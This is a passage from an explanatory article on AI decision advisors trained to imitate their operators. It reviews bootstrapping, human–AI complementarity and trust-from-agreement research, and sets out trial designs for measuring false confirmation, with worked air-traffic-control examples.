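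Later reviews found the same pattern across many tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 task settings from 78 papers. On average, people's judgements correlated 0.55 with the right answers, and the predictions of models of those people correlated 0.64. The published version (2008) covers 249 settings. The 0.64 may overstate the models' accuracy, since it comes from the fitted equations and not from tests on new cases. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which people received feedback and found an average gain of 0.07 over 52 tasks. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, though the paper reports no clear evidence that expertise explains the difference. In a subset of the studies, correcting for measurement error and similar distortions raised the overall gain to 0.23.

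Camerer (1981) concluded in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that bootstrapping improves judgements "slightly" under almost any realistic conditions. Slight gains can still be worth having, and Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, cites three studies in which the method improved companies' production decisions. An advisor trained only on its operator can therefore sometimes improve on her judgement.

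### Why the gain is limited

Goldberg's explanation is that experts get bored, tired and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days, while an equation gives the same judgment each time. Similarly, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict judges' bail decisions and inferred that judges respond to noise as if it were signal (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*).

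The research on bootstrapping splits accuracy into parts with the lens model equation:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

r is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the right answers. Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the right answers, and Rₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the expert's judgements. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high if the expert gives each piece of information roughly the weight it deserves. C reflects any valid knowledge that neither formula expresses, such as the significance of a particular combination of scores. Replacing the expert with the formula that predicts their judgements sets Rₛ to 1 and removes the C term, leaving G × Rₑ.

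For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. Perfect consistency raised the correlation by about 0.07, but losing the knowledge in the C term lowered it by nearly 0.05, so the net gain was only about 0.03. The model kept the psychologist's misplaced weights. With ideal weights the correlation would have been 0.46, and a simple formula developed from patients' diagnoses reached 0.44. Replacing the psychologist with the model closed about a fifth of the gap between the psychologist and that formula.

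Correlations also don't detect constant errors. If our controller always left two miles too many, her margins would still correlate perfectly with the right ones. The bootstrapping studies therefore don't measure a constant bias like hers, and a model of her habit would reproduce it in full.

It is also doubtful that the gain comes from capturing anyone's expertise. In 1979 Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared models of judges with formulas whose weights were random in size, except that each piece of information counted in the sensible direction. The correlations with the right answers were:

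| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
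| Values of ellipses, set by a hidden rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every task. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which information matters and in which direction, but bad at combining it. On this evidence, most of the benefit comes from consistently using a sensible formula, and fitting it to one person adds little. The one published failure of bootstrapping that Dawes knew of supports this. In a study by Libby, bank loan officers correctly predicted whether a firm would soon go bankrupt for 74% of firms, and models of the officers did so for 72%. Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios and found that most of the models then beat their officers. But predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right for 80% of firms.

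Goldberg proposed bootstrapping only for settings where the right answers aren't available in time to learn from. Air traffic control may not be such a setting, because radar records how far apart aircraft passed and how many extra miles they flew. A vendor who has outcome data and still trains only on the operator's decisions should explain why.

A group model removes bias somewhat better than a personal one, because people's individual quirks partly cancel out. The average rating of Goldberg's 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of that average correlated 0.33. Errors that the whole group shares do not cancel out. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a model of judges will repeat any misconceptions they have in common. If training taught a whole control room to leave two unneeded miles, the group model will leave them too.

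These figures are all for models that predict the expert's judgements well. A model built on as few decisions as MAHALO's personal models can make errors that the operator never made.

### Joint gains need errors that differ

The table of controller errors also shows when it pays to combine two judgements. For an equal average, the mean squared error is

((b₁ + b₂)/2)² + (s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂)/4

where ρ is the correlation between the two random errors. With an unbiased, independent advisor the result was 1.81. If their random errors correlated at 0.7, perhaps because both relied on the same faulty wind forecast, it would be 2.34. If the advisor's random errors were independent but it shared her habit of leaving two extra miles, the result would be 4.81. Averaging cannot reduce a bias that both of them have.

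The equal average's error of 1.81 is much lower than the controller's alone but higher than the advisor's, which is 1. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that beating the unaided human is easy when the AI is more accurate, because people can do it by simply following the AI. Beating both the human and the AI, which researchers call complementarity, is harder. Our controller could do it by giving the advice a weight of 6.25/7.25, or 0.86, which would bring the error down to 0.86. Her own judgement would get a weight of only 0.14, but it would still help because its errors are independent of the advisor's. On average, though, human–AI teams do worse than the better of the two alone, according to a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites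 as motivation.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied the same condition with real classifications. They had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort the same distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. A statistical model combined the answers and confidence scores of two people, two programs, or one of each. It estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a program, against about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. Because of this lower correlation, a mixed pair could beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs even when one partner was less accurate, as long as their accuracies were fairly close.

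Steyvers and colleagues conclude that advice should be accurate and as independent as possible from human judgement. They note that this independence is the opposite of what researchers want when they build models to mimic human thinking. It is also the opposite of strategic conformance, at least for the parts of a decision that can be wrong.

A good combination must also give more weight to whichever partner is more likely to be right in each case. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025), neuroscience experts and Llama 2 language models had to tell the real abstract of a study from a version with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding a human to any team of models improved it. When the researchers ignored each partner's confidence, the benefit of adding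 a human was no longer reliable. They deliberately avoided the best models for the task, because a human may have nothing to add to a vastly superior partner. Llama 2 is now several generations old, so the result shows that combining independent judgments can help, but it is little evidence about teams with current models.

In both studies, a formula combined the answers. An operator who combines them in her head has to guess how independent the advisor is, and agreement alone may make her more confident.

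### Measuring what advice adds to what the operator knows

Two equally accurate advisors can differ greatly in value. Suppose an air traffic controller handles 100 conflicts, and in 10 of them a third aircraft makes the usual right turn unsafe, so a left turn is correct. She notices six of these aircraft and chooses a right turn in the other 94 conflicts, so she is correct 96 times. An advisor that also gets 96 right but misses the same four aircraft can't help her correct any mistakes. One that gets 96 right but misses four of the six she notices could help her correct all four of her mistakes.

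Guo and colleagues give a general measure of this difference, the agent-complementary information value:

ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

D stands for the operator's own decisions and V for the advice. R is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only the listed information, knows from past data how it relates to the right answer, and always makes the best choice. With a payoff of 1 for a correct turn and 0 otherwise, R(D) is 0.96. Adding the first advisor's suggestions leaves R at 0.96, so their value is zero. The second advisor proposes a left turn in six cases, the four the operator misses and two she also notices. The ideal decision-maker learns from past data that a left turn is correct whenever either the operator or this advisor chooses it, so R rises to 1.00 and the value of the advice is 0.04. An exact copy of the operator's decisions has a value of zero, however accurate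 she is.

An assessor can estimate the measure without showing anyone the advice. The assessor needs past cases that record the operator's unaided decision, the advisor's suggestion and the right answer. One statistical model predicts the right answer from the decisions alone, and a second predicts it from the decisions and suggestions together. The assessor uses each model to choose the action with the higher expected payoff, then compares the average payoffs on cases that weren't used to train either model. To collect the data, a vendor can run a new advisor alongside the old procedure for some months without showing operators its suggestions.

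A constant bias, such as always proposing two miles too many, does not lower an advisor's score on this measure, because an ideal decision-maker would correct for it. A real controller may not, so the assessor should also report the advisor's bias.

Guo and colleagues tested the measure on 421 people who guessed house prices, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. One AI used two features that the researchers had made meaningless to people by relabelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y". The other used only features people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. In theory, the first AI had much more to add, but people's errors fell by only slightly more with it, 6.24 percentage points against 5.96. When the screen also highlighted where the AI's estimate held information that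 people lacked, errors fell by 6.94 points with the first AI and 5.31 with the second. The researchers designed the task to create the difference in information, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept.

The value of advice is thus an upper limit on how much it can improve decisions, and people can fall well short of it. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed data on people who tried to spot faked videos. Unaided human decisions contained about 15% of all the useful information available, and the AI's predictions about 65%. When people saw the AI's predictions before deciding, their decisions still contained only about 30%. A low value is nevertheless a good reason not to buy an advisor.

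Developers can also use the idea as a training objective. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes fine-tuning language models to find signals in text that existing decisions do not reflect, so an advisor is not rewarded for repeating what the operator already knew.

### Retraining on decisions the advice has shaped

If the vendor retrains the controller's personal model every few months on her latest decisions, those decisions will partly reflect the model's suggestions, which she saw before deciding.

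If the model starts at her true habit of ten miles and she always moves halfway towards its suggestion, her final decisions still average ten, but their standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.75. The retrained model keeps her bias but predicts her decisions better, which a vendor could present as evidence that the system has learned. An assessor who estimated s from these records would also underestimate how much her decisions vary without advice.

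Suppose the first model was slightly wrong and proposed 11 miles. If she moves halfway towards each suggestion, her decisions average 10.5, and the next model proposes 10.5. The model after that proposes 10.25, so the mistake fades. This works only because her first judgement stays at 10. If she accepts every suggestion unchanged, her decisions average 11, the next model proposes 11 again, and retraining never corrects the mistake.

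The controller's own habit may also shift. If it moves halfway towards what she did in each round, her habit and the model end up matching perfectly at about 10.33 miles, although neither started there. Her bias has then grown from 2 miles to 2.33, and its square from 4 to 5.44. How far real operators' habits shift in this way would have to be measured, and it matters more the longer they use the system.

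The vendor can limit the problem by recording whether each decision followed advice, and by withholding advice in a random sample of cases where that is safe. A model trained only on the unadvised cases no longer learns directly from its own suggestions. But it would still learn a habit that months of advice had changed, so someone also has to compare the unadvised decisions with the assessors' answers periodically. In the last example, that check would show the controller now leaves a third of a mile more than she did before she had an advisor.

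## Why agreement raises confidence and trust

When an advisor repeats an operator's own choice, the operator often becomes surer of it and trusts the advisor more. Both reactions can be reasonable, depending on how the advisor arrived at its suggestion.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose every conflict calls for either a left or a right turn, and our controller picks the correct one 70% of the time. (Real controllers do much better, but the figure keeps the arithmetic simple.) A colleague who is also right 70% of the time judges the same traffic, and his errors are independent of hers. Both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of conflicts, and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They agree only in these conflicts, so when they agree the chance that she is right is

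0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84

An advisor that copies her agrees in the 0.70 of conflicts she gets right and also in the 0.30 she gets wrong. Its agreement leaves her where she started:

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30) = 0.70

Many real systems will fall somewhere in between. Suppose an advisor copies her half the time and otherwise judges independently, with 70% accuracy. When she is right, it agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. When she is wrong, it agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The chance that she is right when it agrees is therefore

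(0.7 × 0.85) / (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.65) = 0.595 / 0.79 = 0.75

The table adds an independent advisor that is right 90% of the time:

| Advisor | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Agrees overall | Chance she is right if they agree | Chance she is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 58% | 84% | 50% |
| Copies half the time | 85% | 65% | 79% | 75% | 50% |
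| Copies always | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | Never disagrees |
| Independent, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 66% | 95% | 21% |

The first three advisors are equally accurate, but their agreement should raise her confidence by 14 percentage points, five points and zero, respectively. An advisor's agreement is evidence that she is right only to the extent that the advisor agrees less often when she is wrong. Disagreement from the half-copy should lower her confidence as much as disagreement from the colleague, because the half-copy contradicts her only when it has judged independently.

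Independent agreement is stronger evidence when there are more options, because two people who are both wrong will often choose different wrong options. If there were four possible manoeuvres and the errors were spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the colleague's agreement would raise her chance of being right from 70% to 94%, while a copy's agreement would leave it unchanged.

A personal model differs slightly from a pure copy because it repeats her habit, which may differ from today's choice. Suppose she makes 30 errors in every 100 conflicts, and 10 of them are slips, in which she departs from a habit that would have been right. The model disagrees with her in those 10 conflicts and agrees in the other 90, of which she gets 70 right. Its agreement rules out a slip, which raises her chance of being right from 70% to 78% (70/90). It does not protect her from the 20 errors that come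 from the habit itself.

An assessor can find these figures without assuming anything about independence, by taking past cases in which the operator's unaided choice matched the advisor's suggestion and counting how often that choice was right. If that share is no higher than the operator's usual accuracy, agreement should not make her more confident.

### Counting one judgement twice

Treating a copy as a second opinion is an example of what economists call correlation neglect, which means treating pieces of information as independent when they partly come from the same source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested for it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by asking people to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0. The other group saw the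 first computer's 12 and the averages of that 12 with each of the other three estimates (10.5, 11 and 6).

Both groups had the same information, because anyone who sees 12 and 10.5 can work out that the missing estimate is 9. The best answer for both was the average of the four original estimates, 7.75. Someone who simply averages the four numbers in the second version gets 9.88, having counted the 12 several times over. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. (The true number was 10, so double counting happened to help in this task.)

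The groups differed in the predicted direction in nine of ten tasks. Enke and Zimmermann report in their appendix that the median score was 0.68 for people who saw the averages and 0.05 for the others, on a scale from 0 (no neglect) to 1 (complete neglect). The error cost people almost half of what they could typically earn for accuracy. When the researchers tripled the payments, people spent longer on the tasks but did no better. Most people either handled the overlap correctly or ignored it almost completely.

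These people knew exactly how the computers produced the numbers and had to pass a quiz on it before starting. An operator who does not know that a system learned from her own record is even less likely to make the correction.

However, the neglect disappeared when there were only two computers and one average. It returned when the researchers added two more messages based on the same two estimates, although the arithmetic was no harder. It shrank when people alternated between overlapping and separate information, which drew their attention to the difference. A controller may therefore cope well with a single advisor if someone tells her where its suggestions come from, but may do worse with several tools trained on the same record. The experiment does not settle either point, because people combined other sources' estimates rather than comparing advice with their own judgement.

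Studies of AI advice show a similar response to agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data, along with the separate output for each kind. People followed the AI's advice more when the separate outputs agreed, although it was right 75% of the time either way. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people also revised their answers to follow a panel of AI advisors more often when the panel was in consensus. This improved their accuracy in two of the three tasks. When the panel was divided, people more often kept a first answer that was correct.

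Those two studies concern agreement among AI outputs. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment on agreement with the operator's own first judgement, in which people's certainty rose more after AI advice that agreed with them. Some rise is justified if the advice is independent. An assessor would have to compare the rise with how often the operators were right when the advisor agreed to decide whether it is too large.

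### Why a copy can look better than an expert

An operator who never learns which decisions were right cannot count an advisor's errors, but she can notice how often it agrees with her. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the agreement rate for two independent judges choosing between two options:

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

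Here a is the operator's accuracy and b is the advisor's. For a controller who is right 70% of the time and an independent advisor who is right 90% of the time, the agreement rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If she mistakes this rate for the advisor's accuracy, she will think the advisor is slightly less accurate than she is. By the same reasoning, she will think an advisor that copies her choices is always right, because it always agrees with her.

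If an operator is right in 70% of cases, a perfect advisor would agree with her in only those cases, so one that agrees more often must be repeating some of her errors. If it agrees in 85% of cases, at least 15 of every 100 are errors they share, which is half of the 30 she makes. A buyer who roughly knows the operator's unaided accuracy can therefore treat a very high agreement rate as a warning, even without knowing the advisor's accuracy.

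Pescetelli and Yeung tested how people judge advisors in three experiments. Participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, decided which held more, received advice from a virtual advisor and then gave a final answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 70% of the time. Half the participants learned after each trial whether their final answer was right.

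In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisors' judgements were independent of the participants', and some advisors were right 80% of the time and others 60%. Participants were more influenced by the more accurate advisors, even without feedback. Agreement was a useful guide to accuracy because the more accurate advisors agreed with participants more often.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, removed this link by setting accuracy and agreement separately, each at about 80% or 60%. Without feedback, people rated advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy made no reliable difference to the ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how far the advice moved their answers, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but agreement still raised the ratings a little, even when advisors were equally accurate.

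The third experiment suggests that agreement raises trust more when people already feel sure. All three advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed more when the participant was right and confident, another when the participant was right but unsure, and the third equally often in both cases. Without feedback, people rated the advisor who backed their confident answers highest, though the difference between it and the one who backed their unsure answers was not statistically significant. With feedback, they rated the advisor who backed their confident answers lowest and the one who backed their unsure answers highest. A personal model probably matches a controller best in familiar conflicts, where she is also likely to be most confident, so its agreement may raise her trust in the same way.

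### Choosing between an accurate advisor and an agreeing one

Operators often decide which advisor to consult in the first place. Jaquiery and Yeung, in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, report nine experiments on this choice, with 360 people in the analysis. Participants first worked with each of two computerised advisors and then chose which to hear from on each new question. Some judged boxes of dots. Others judged whether historical events happened before or after a given year, or placed them on a timeline. The table shows how often people chose the advisor named first:

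| Choice of advisors | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Agreeing over accurate | 46% | 51% | 17% |

The figures of 45%, 52%, 46% and 51% do not differ reliably from an even split. Without feedback, people preferred the advisor who agreed with them more. In the dots version, the two advisors were equally accurate, but the one who agreed less was more useful when the participant was wrong, pointing out the error 83% of the time, compared with 39% for the other. Feedback seems to have weakened the preference for agreement, from 63% to 52% in the dates task, but the difference was not significant.

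In the bottom row, people had to choose between an advisor that agreed with them and one that was accurate. Without feedback, some strongly favoured the agreeing advisor and others the accurate one, and the group as a whole had no preference. With feedback, they chose the accurate advisor 83% of the time. These choices do not support the simple claim that people want to hear their own opinions. The accurate advisor was the better choice, since on the timeline it cut people's average error by 9.7 years, compared with 1.5 years for the agreeing one.

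Jaquiery and Yeung had expected people to favor the agreeing advisor when there was no feedback. One explanation they offer is that it agreed just as often when people were guessing as when they were sure, which may have made them suspicious. If so, users may be less suspicious of a model that mostly matches their confident choices than of one that copies their choices regardless of confidence.

Even though people have no overall preference, their choices are a poor basis for deciding which advisor to buy. People who cannot see outcomes may be as likely to pick the advisor that repeats their mistakes as the one that corrects them.

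### Reliance on machine learning models

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found a similar effect with software. In their first experiment, 301 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For the first 20 predictions, the researchers chose cases in which most people confidently gave the same answer. A machine learning model gave that answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but it was right in 70% of them for every group.

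All groups then received identical advice on ten harder cases. People whose model had agreed with them more often believed it was more accurate and competent, and they were more likely to follow its advice. The earlier agreement gave them no information about the model's accuracy, so they followed its bad advice more often as well as its good advice.

In a third experiment, with 402 people, participants relied less on a model that had contradicted their confident answers, but only if it had also agreed with them mainly on confident answers. If it had agreed mostly when they felt unsure, the contradictions did not change how much they relied on it. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they are sure of.

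The evidence is mixed. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. In the first phase, the AI tool agreed with each person on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. More agreement made people more confident in their predictions when they received no feedback, but it did not clearly make them rely on the tool more. Reliance appeared to rise between the lowest and middle levels of agreement, but there was no sign that it rose further.

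Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the tool that agreed with them most because it seemed redundant. They had also told everyone that the tool's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often rearrests occur. This perhaps gave people less need to judge the tool by agreement. The result is worrying for a matching advisor in a different way, because the operator may get little use from the tool and still come away more confident.

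### What feedback changes

Feedback gives people a better way than agreement to judge a model's accuracy, even if the feedback doesn't cover every decision. In the second experiment by Lu and Yin, 466 people learned only the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was 50% or 80%. After that, their reliance on the model depended on this figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect. But those who saw the 80% figure still rated the model that agreed with them more often as more competent.

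People also need feedback to judge conversational systems. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with language models that argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. With feedback after each conversation, people followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, they followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, so they did not learn to distrust an assistant that was wrong in all four conversations. The experiments did not vary how often the assistant agreed with people, but they show that users may learn little about an advisor's accuracy from talking to it.

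In practice, feedback may be late or incomplete. Lu and Yin point out that a college never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done. Our controller sees that A passed ten miles from B, and may credit both her turn and the advisor that proposed it. The radar does not show that a smaller turn would also have worked. If C happened to climb out of the way, she may not learn that she and the advisor had both overlooked C.

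Even an advisor with high overall accuracy may miss the same aircraft that an operator misses. Its accuracy would therefore justify trusting it when she has no view of her own, but not feeling surer when it agrees with her. Alongside the overall accuracy figure, operators should see how often the advisor was right when they were wrong.

### Whether it is irrational to prefer agreement

Pescetelli and Yeung argue that in many ordinary situations a person can reasonably trust advisors because they agree with her, though this may seem circular. Their formula shows why. A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an independent advisor in 54% of cases if the advisor is right 60% of the time, and in 66% if the advisor is right 90% of the time. Judging by agreement, she underestimates the better advisor but still ranks the two correctly without knowing any outcomes.

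This depends on her being right more than half the time. If she is right only 40% of the time, she will agree with the weaker advisor in 48% of cases and with the better one in 42%, so she will pick the weaker one if she judges them by agreement. If she is right half the time, she will agree with every independent advisor half the time, so she can't use agreement to tell which is better.

The method also requires independent errors. Given the correct answer, the advisor's suggestion must not depend on the operator's choice. A matching advisor violates this assumption however skilled the operator is. When she is wrong, an independent advisor that is right 90% of the time repeats her mistake in only 10% of cases, whereas a copy always repeats it. An operator who is right 99% of the time has few errors to repeat, but she still gains nothing from the copy's agreement, and her rare errors may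 be the ones that matter most.

Whether she is being irrational depends on what she knows. If the vendor presents the system as an independent check, her misplaced confidence is the vendor's fault. If she knows that it learned from her record and still treats its agreement as a second opinion, she makes the same mistake as the people in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment. The defence also does not cover people who still gave some credit for agreement after feedback showed them that two advisors were equally accurate.

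A vendor should at least tell operators what the advisor learned from and which of its suggestions involved a separate check. Suppose the system imitates the controller's choice of turn but calculates the distance to C from radar data. Its finding that C is clear can reassure her, but she should not take reassurance from its agreement on the turn.

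## Measuring false confirmation and overreliance in a trial

To find out whether an advisory system improves decisions, an assessor has to know what operators would have decided without it. A log of accepted suggestions does not contain that information, so a trial has to collect it. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. The operator decides each case before seeing any advice and rates how sure she is.
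2. The researchers choose at random which advisor, if any, she then hears from. If one control room used the new system and another did not, differences between the rooms could look like effects of the advice.
3. A group without advice looks at each case again, for as long as the other groups do, and decides a second time. People correct some errors and make some new ones simply because someone asks them twice.
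4. Assessors who do not know which group a decision came from score it against a standard that depends on neither the operator nor the advisor. For a diagnosis this could be a later biopsy, and for a turn the resulting distances and detours.
5. The researchers sort the decisions by whether the first judgement was right, whether the advice agreed with it, and whether the operator then changed her mind.

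Asking people for a first answer makes the trial unlike most control rooms, where advice arrives before the controller has decided, and it may also change how people use the advice. Another group should therefore see the advice straight away, so that the researchers can compare the groups' final accuracy. Wrong advice can mislead people in either order. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study by Pesapane and colleagues, who manipulated an AI's output. Radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases when it came first, and revised their own reading in 61 of 180 when it came second.

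Researchers cannot choose the cases in which a real advisor's suggestion matches the user's first judgement, and matches are probably more common in easy cases. To isolate the effect of agreement, they need a second, smaller trial with scripted advice, which they randomly assign to match or differ from that judgement. Some of this advice will be wrong, so they should run the trial in a simulator.

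### A thousand decisions with two advisors

Suppose controllers make 1,000 choices between a left and a right turn, and their first judgement is right in 700. A matching advisor repeats the first judgement in 95% of cases, whether it is right or wrong. An independent advisor is right in 85% of cases, whatever the controller thinks. Controllers keep their first judgement when the advice agrees, and adopt contrary advice 40% of the time. With these invented figures, the decisions sort as follows:

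| First judgement | Advice | Matching advisor: cases | Finally right | Independent advisor: cases | Finally right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 665 | 665 | 595 | 595 |
| Right | Wrong | 35 | 21 | 105 | 63 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 6 | 255 | 102 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 285 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 692 | 1,000 | 760 |

The matching advisor contradicts 5% of the 700 right judgements, which is 35, and 5% of the 300 wrong ones, which is 15. Controllers give way in 40% of each, so they spoil 14 right judgements and correct 6 wrong ones:

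accuracy = (700 − 14 + 6) / 1,000 = 69.2%

The independent advisor contradicts 15% of the right judgements (105) and 85% of the wrong ones (255). Controllers spoil 42 and correct 102:

accuracy = (700 − 42 + 102) / 1,000 = 76.0%

The final decision agrees with the matching advisor in 950 + 20 = 970 cases, or 97%, and with the independent advisor in 640 + 144 = 784 cases, or 78%. A buyer who compares acceptance rates will choose the matching advisor, even though controllers do slightly worse with it than they did alone.

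Other common measures are no better. The rate at which controllers switch to contrary advice is 40% with both advisors. Counting only the right judgements that the advice overturned makes the matching advisor look three times safer, with 14 such cases against 42. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four standard outcomes of reliance, all of which require the advice to differ from the first judgement. With the matching advisor, this rule leaves only 50 of the 1,000 decisions to analyse and excludes the 285 in which controller and advisor are both wrong.

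Those 285 errors are only an upper limit on the harm, because controllers might not have corrected all of them without advice. Assessors need the unaided group to estimate how many they would have corrected. If controllers who look again without advice correct 10% of their errors, and controllers whose advisor agrees with them correct only 2%, then the reassurance kept them from correcting about 23 of the 285 errors (8%).

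The controllers in this example are equally likely to adopt right and wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people's accuracy as depending on how well they can tell right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice in general. Accepting advice more readily helps when the AI is much more accurate than the person and hurts when the AI is less accurate. If the controllers accepted all advice, they would be right 85% of the time with the independent advisor and 68% of the time with the matching one.

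Better discernment helps too, but only if the advice sometimes differs from what the operator thinks. If controllers adopted 60% of correct contrary advice and 20% of wrong contrary advice, their accuracy would rise to 83.2% with the independent advisor and 70.2% with the matching one. With perfect discernment, it would reach 95.5% with the independent advisor and 71.5% with the matching one. Training operators to question a matching advisor's contrary suggestions is of little use because the advisor makes so few.

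A trial also has to be large enough to distinguish real differences from chance. With 1,000 decisions in each group, two equally accurate groups will differ by more than four percentage points in about one trial in 20. A trial of this size would detect the gap between the two advisors, but not the drop of 0.8 points from the controllers' unaided accuracy. Comparing each final decision with the same controller's first judgement removes much of this noise. The researchers also need enough controllers, because they can learn less about controllers in general from 1,000 decisions by ten people than from 1,000 decisions by a hundred.

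### Physicians and an AI that are wrong together

Rosenbacke used a similar procedure with eleven Swedish physicians. Each judged whether ten young children would have recurrent ear infections, based on a few facts such as the number of earlier infections. The physicians then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their answer. Finally, they saw how much weight the AI gave each fact and could revise again. The AI was right about six of the ten children, but Rosenbacke told the physicians to assume it had passed validation and met national guidelines.

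| Share of right diagnoses | All 110 | AI right (66) | AI wrong (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 50% | 53% | 45% |
| After the AI's prediction | 53% | 67% | 32% |
| After the explanation | 57% | 79% | 25% |

The overall gain was modest because a large loss where the AI was wrong offset much of the large improvement where it was right. When the prediction contradicted them, physicians adopted it in 9 of 31 cases where it was right and 6 of 20 where it was wrong. Both rates are about 30%, so the physicians were no better than the controllers in the invented example at telling good advice from bad.

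In 24 cases the physician's first diagnosis and the AI's prediction were both wrong, and no physician changed the diagnosis after seeing the prediction. Rosenbacke attributes two-thirds of all errors in the study to false confirmation, but the study's counts support a lower share. After the physicians saw the prediction, 52 errors remained, and these 24 cases made up 46% of them. After they saw the explanation, 47 errors remained. Rosenbacke counts 29 of these as false confirmations, but the 29 include cases in which the physician was right at first and switched to a wrong diagnosis after seeing the prediction.

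The study also had no group that reconsidered without advice. The physicians learned nothing new about the child between the first and second answer, so they might have kept all 24 errors anyway. In that case the AI failed to catch the errors but did not entrench them. The missing group also makes the gain after the explanation hard to interpret, because the explanation always came with a third look at the case. The interviews are better evidence than the kept errors that the AI's agreement reassured physicians. One said of the cases where the AI agreed, "I don't change where I'm already correct". Only one of the eleven went back to such cases to look for a mistake.

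Rosenbacke and co-authors later reanalysed 4,512 melanoma diagnoses by 109 clinicians and found that the AI overturned enough correct diagnoses to offset most of the errors it corrected, especially among the most experienced clinicians. In their response, Wies and colleagues noted that in 3.9% of cases clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. They suspect that unrealistic explanations were the cause. Because people sometimes change their answers even when the advice agrees with them, a trial needs to measure how often they would do so without advice. Researchers have begun to use the full sorting of outcomes. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* applies it to oncologists who treat lung cancer, with separate counts for experts and nonexperts.

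Sorting the outcomes is particularly useful for judging explanations. Rosenbacke's physicians followed the AI more after the explanation, including when the AI was wrong. But in the radiology study that AuntMinnieEurope describes, heatmaps on the image roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI came first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI for skin conditions. Fluent explanations made laypeople trust the AI more whether or not it was right, and the effect was much weaker in people with clinical training. These differences may arise because a radiologist can look at the highlighted spot and see that nothing is there, while a general list of risk factors gives a physician little to check. An average over all cases could hide such effects, so the assessor should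 report accuracy with and without the explanation separately for right and wrong advice.

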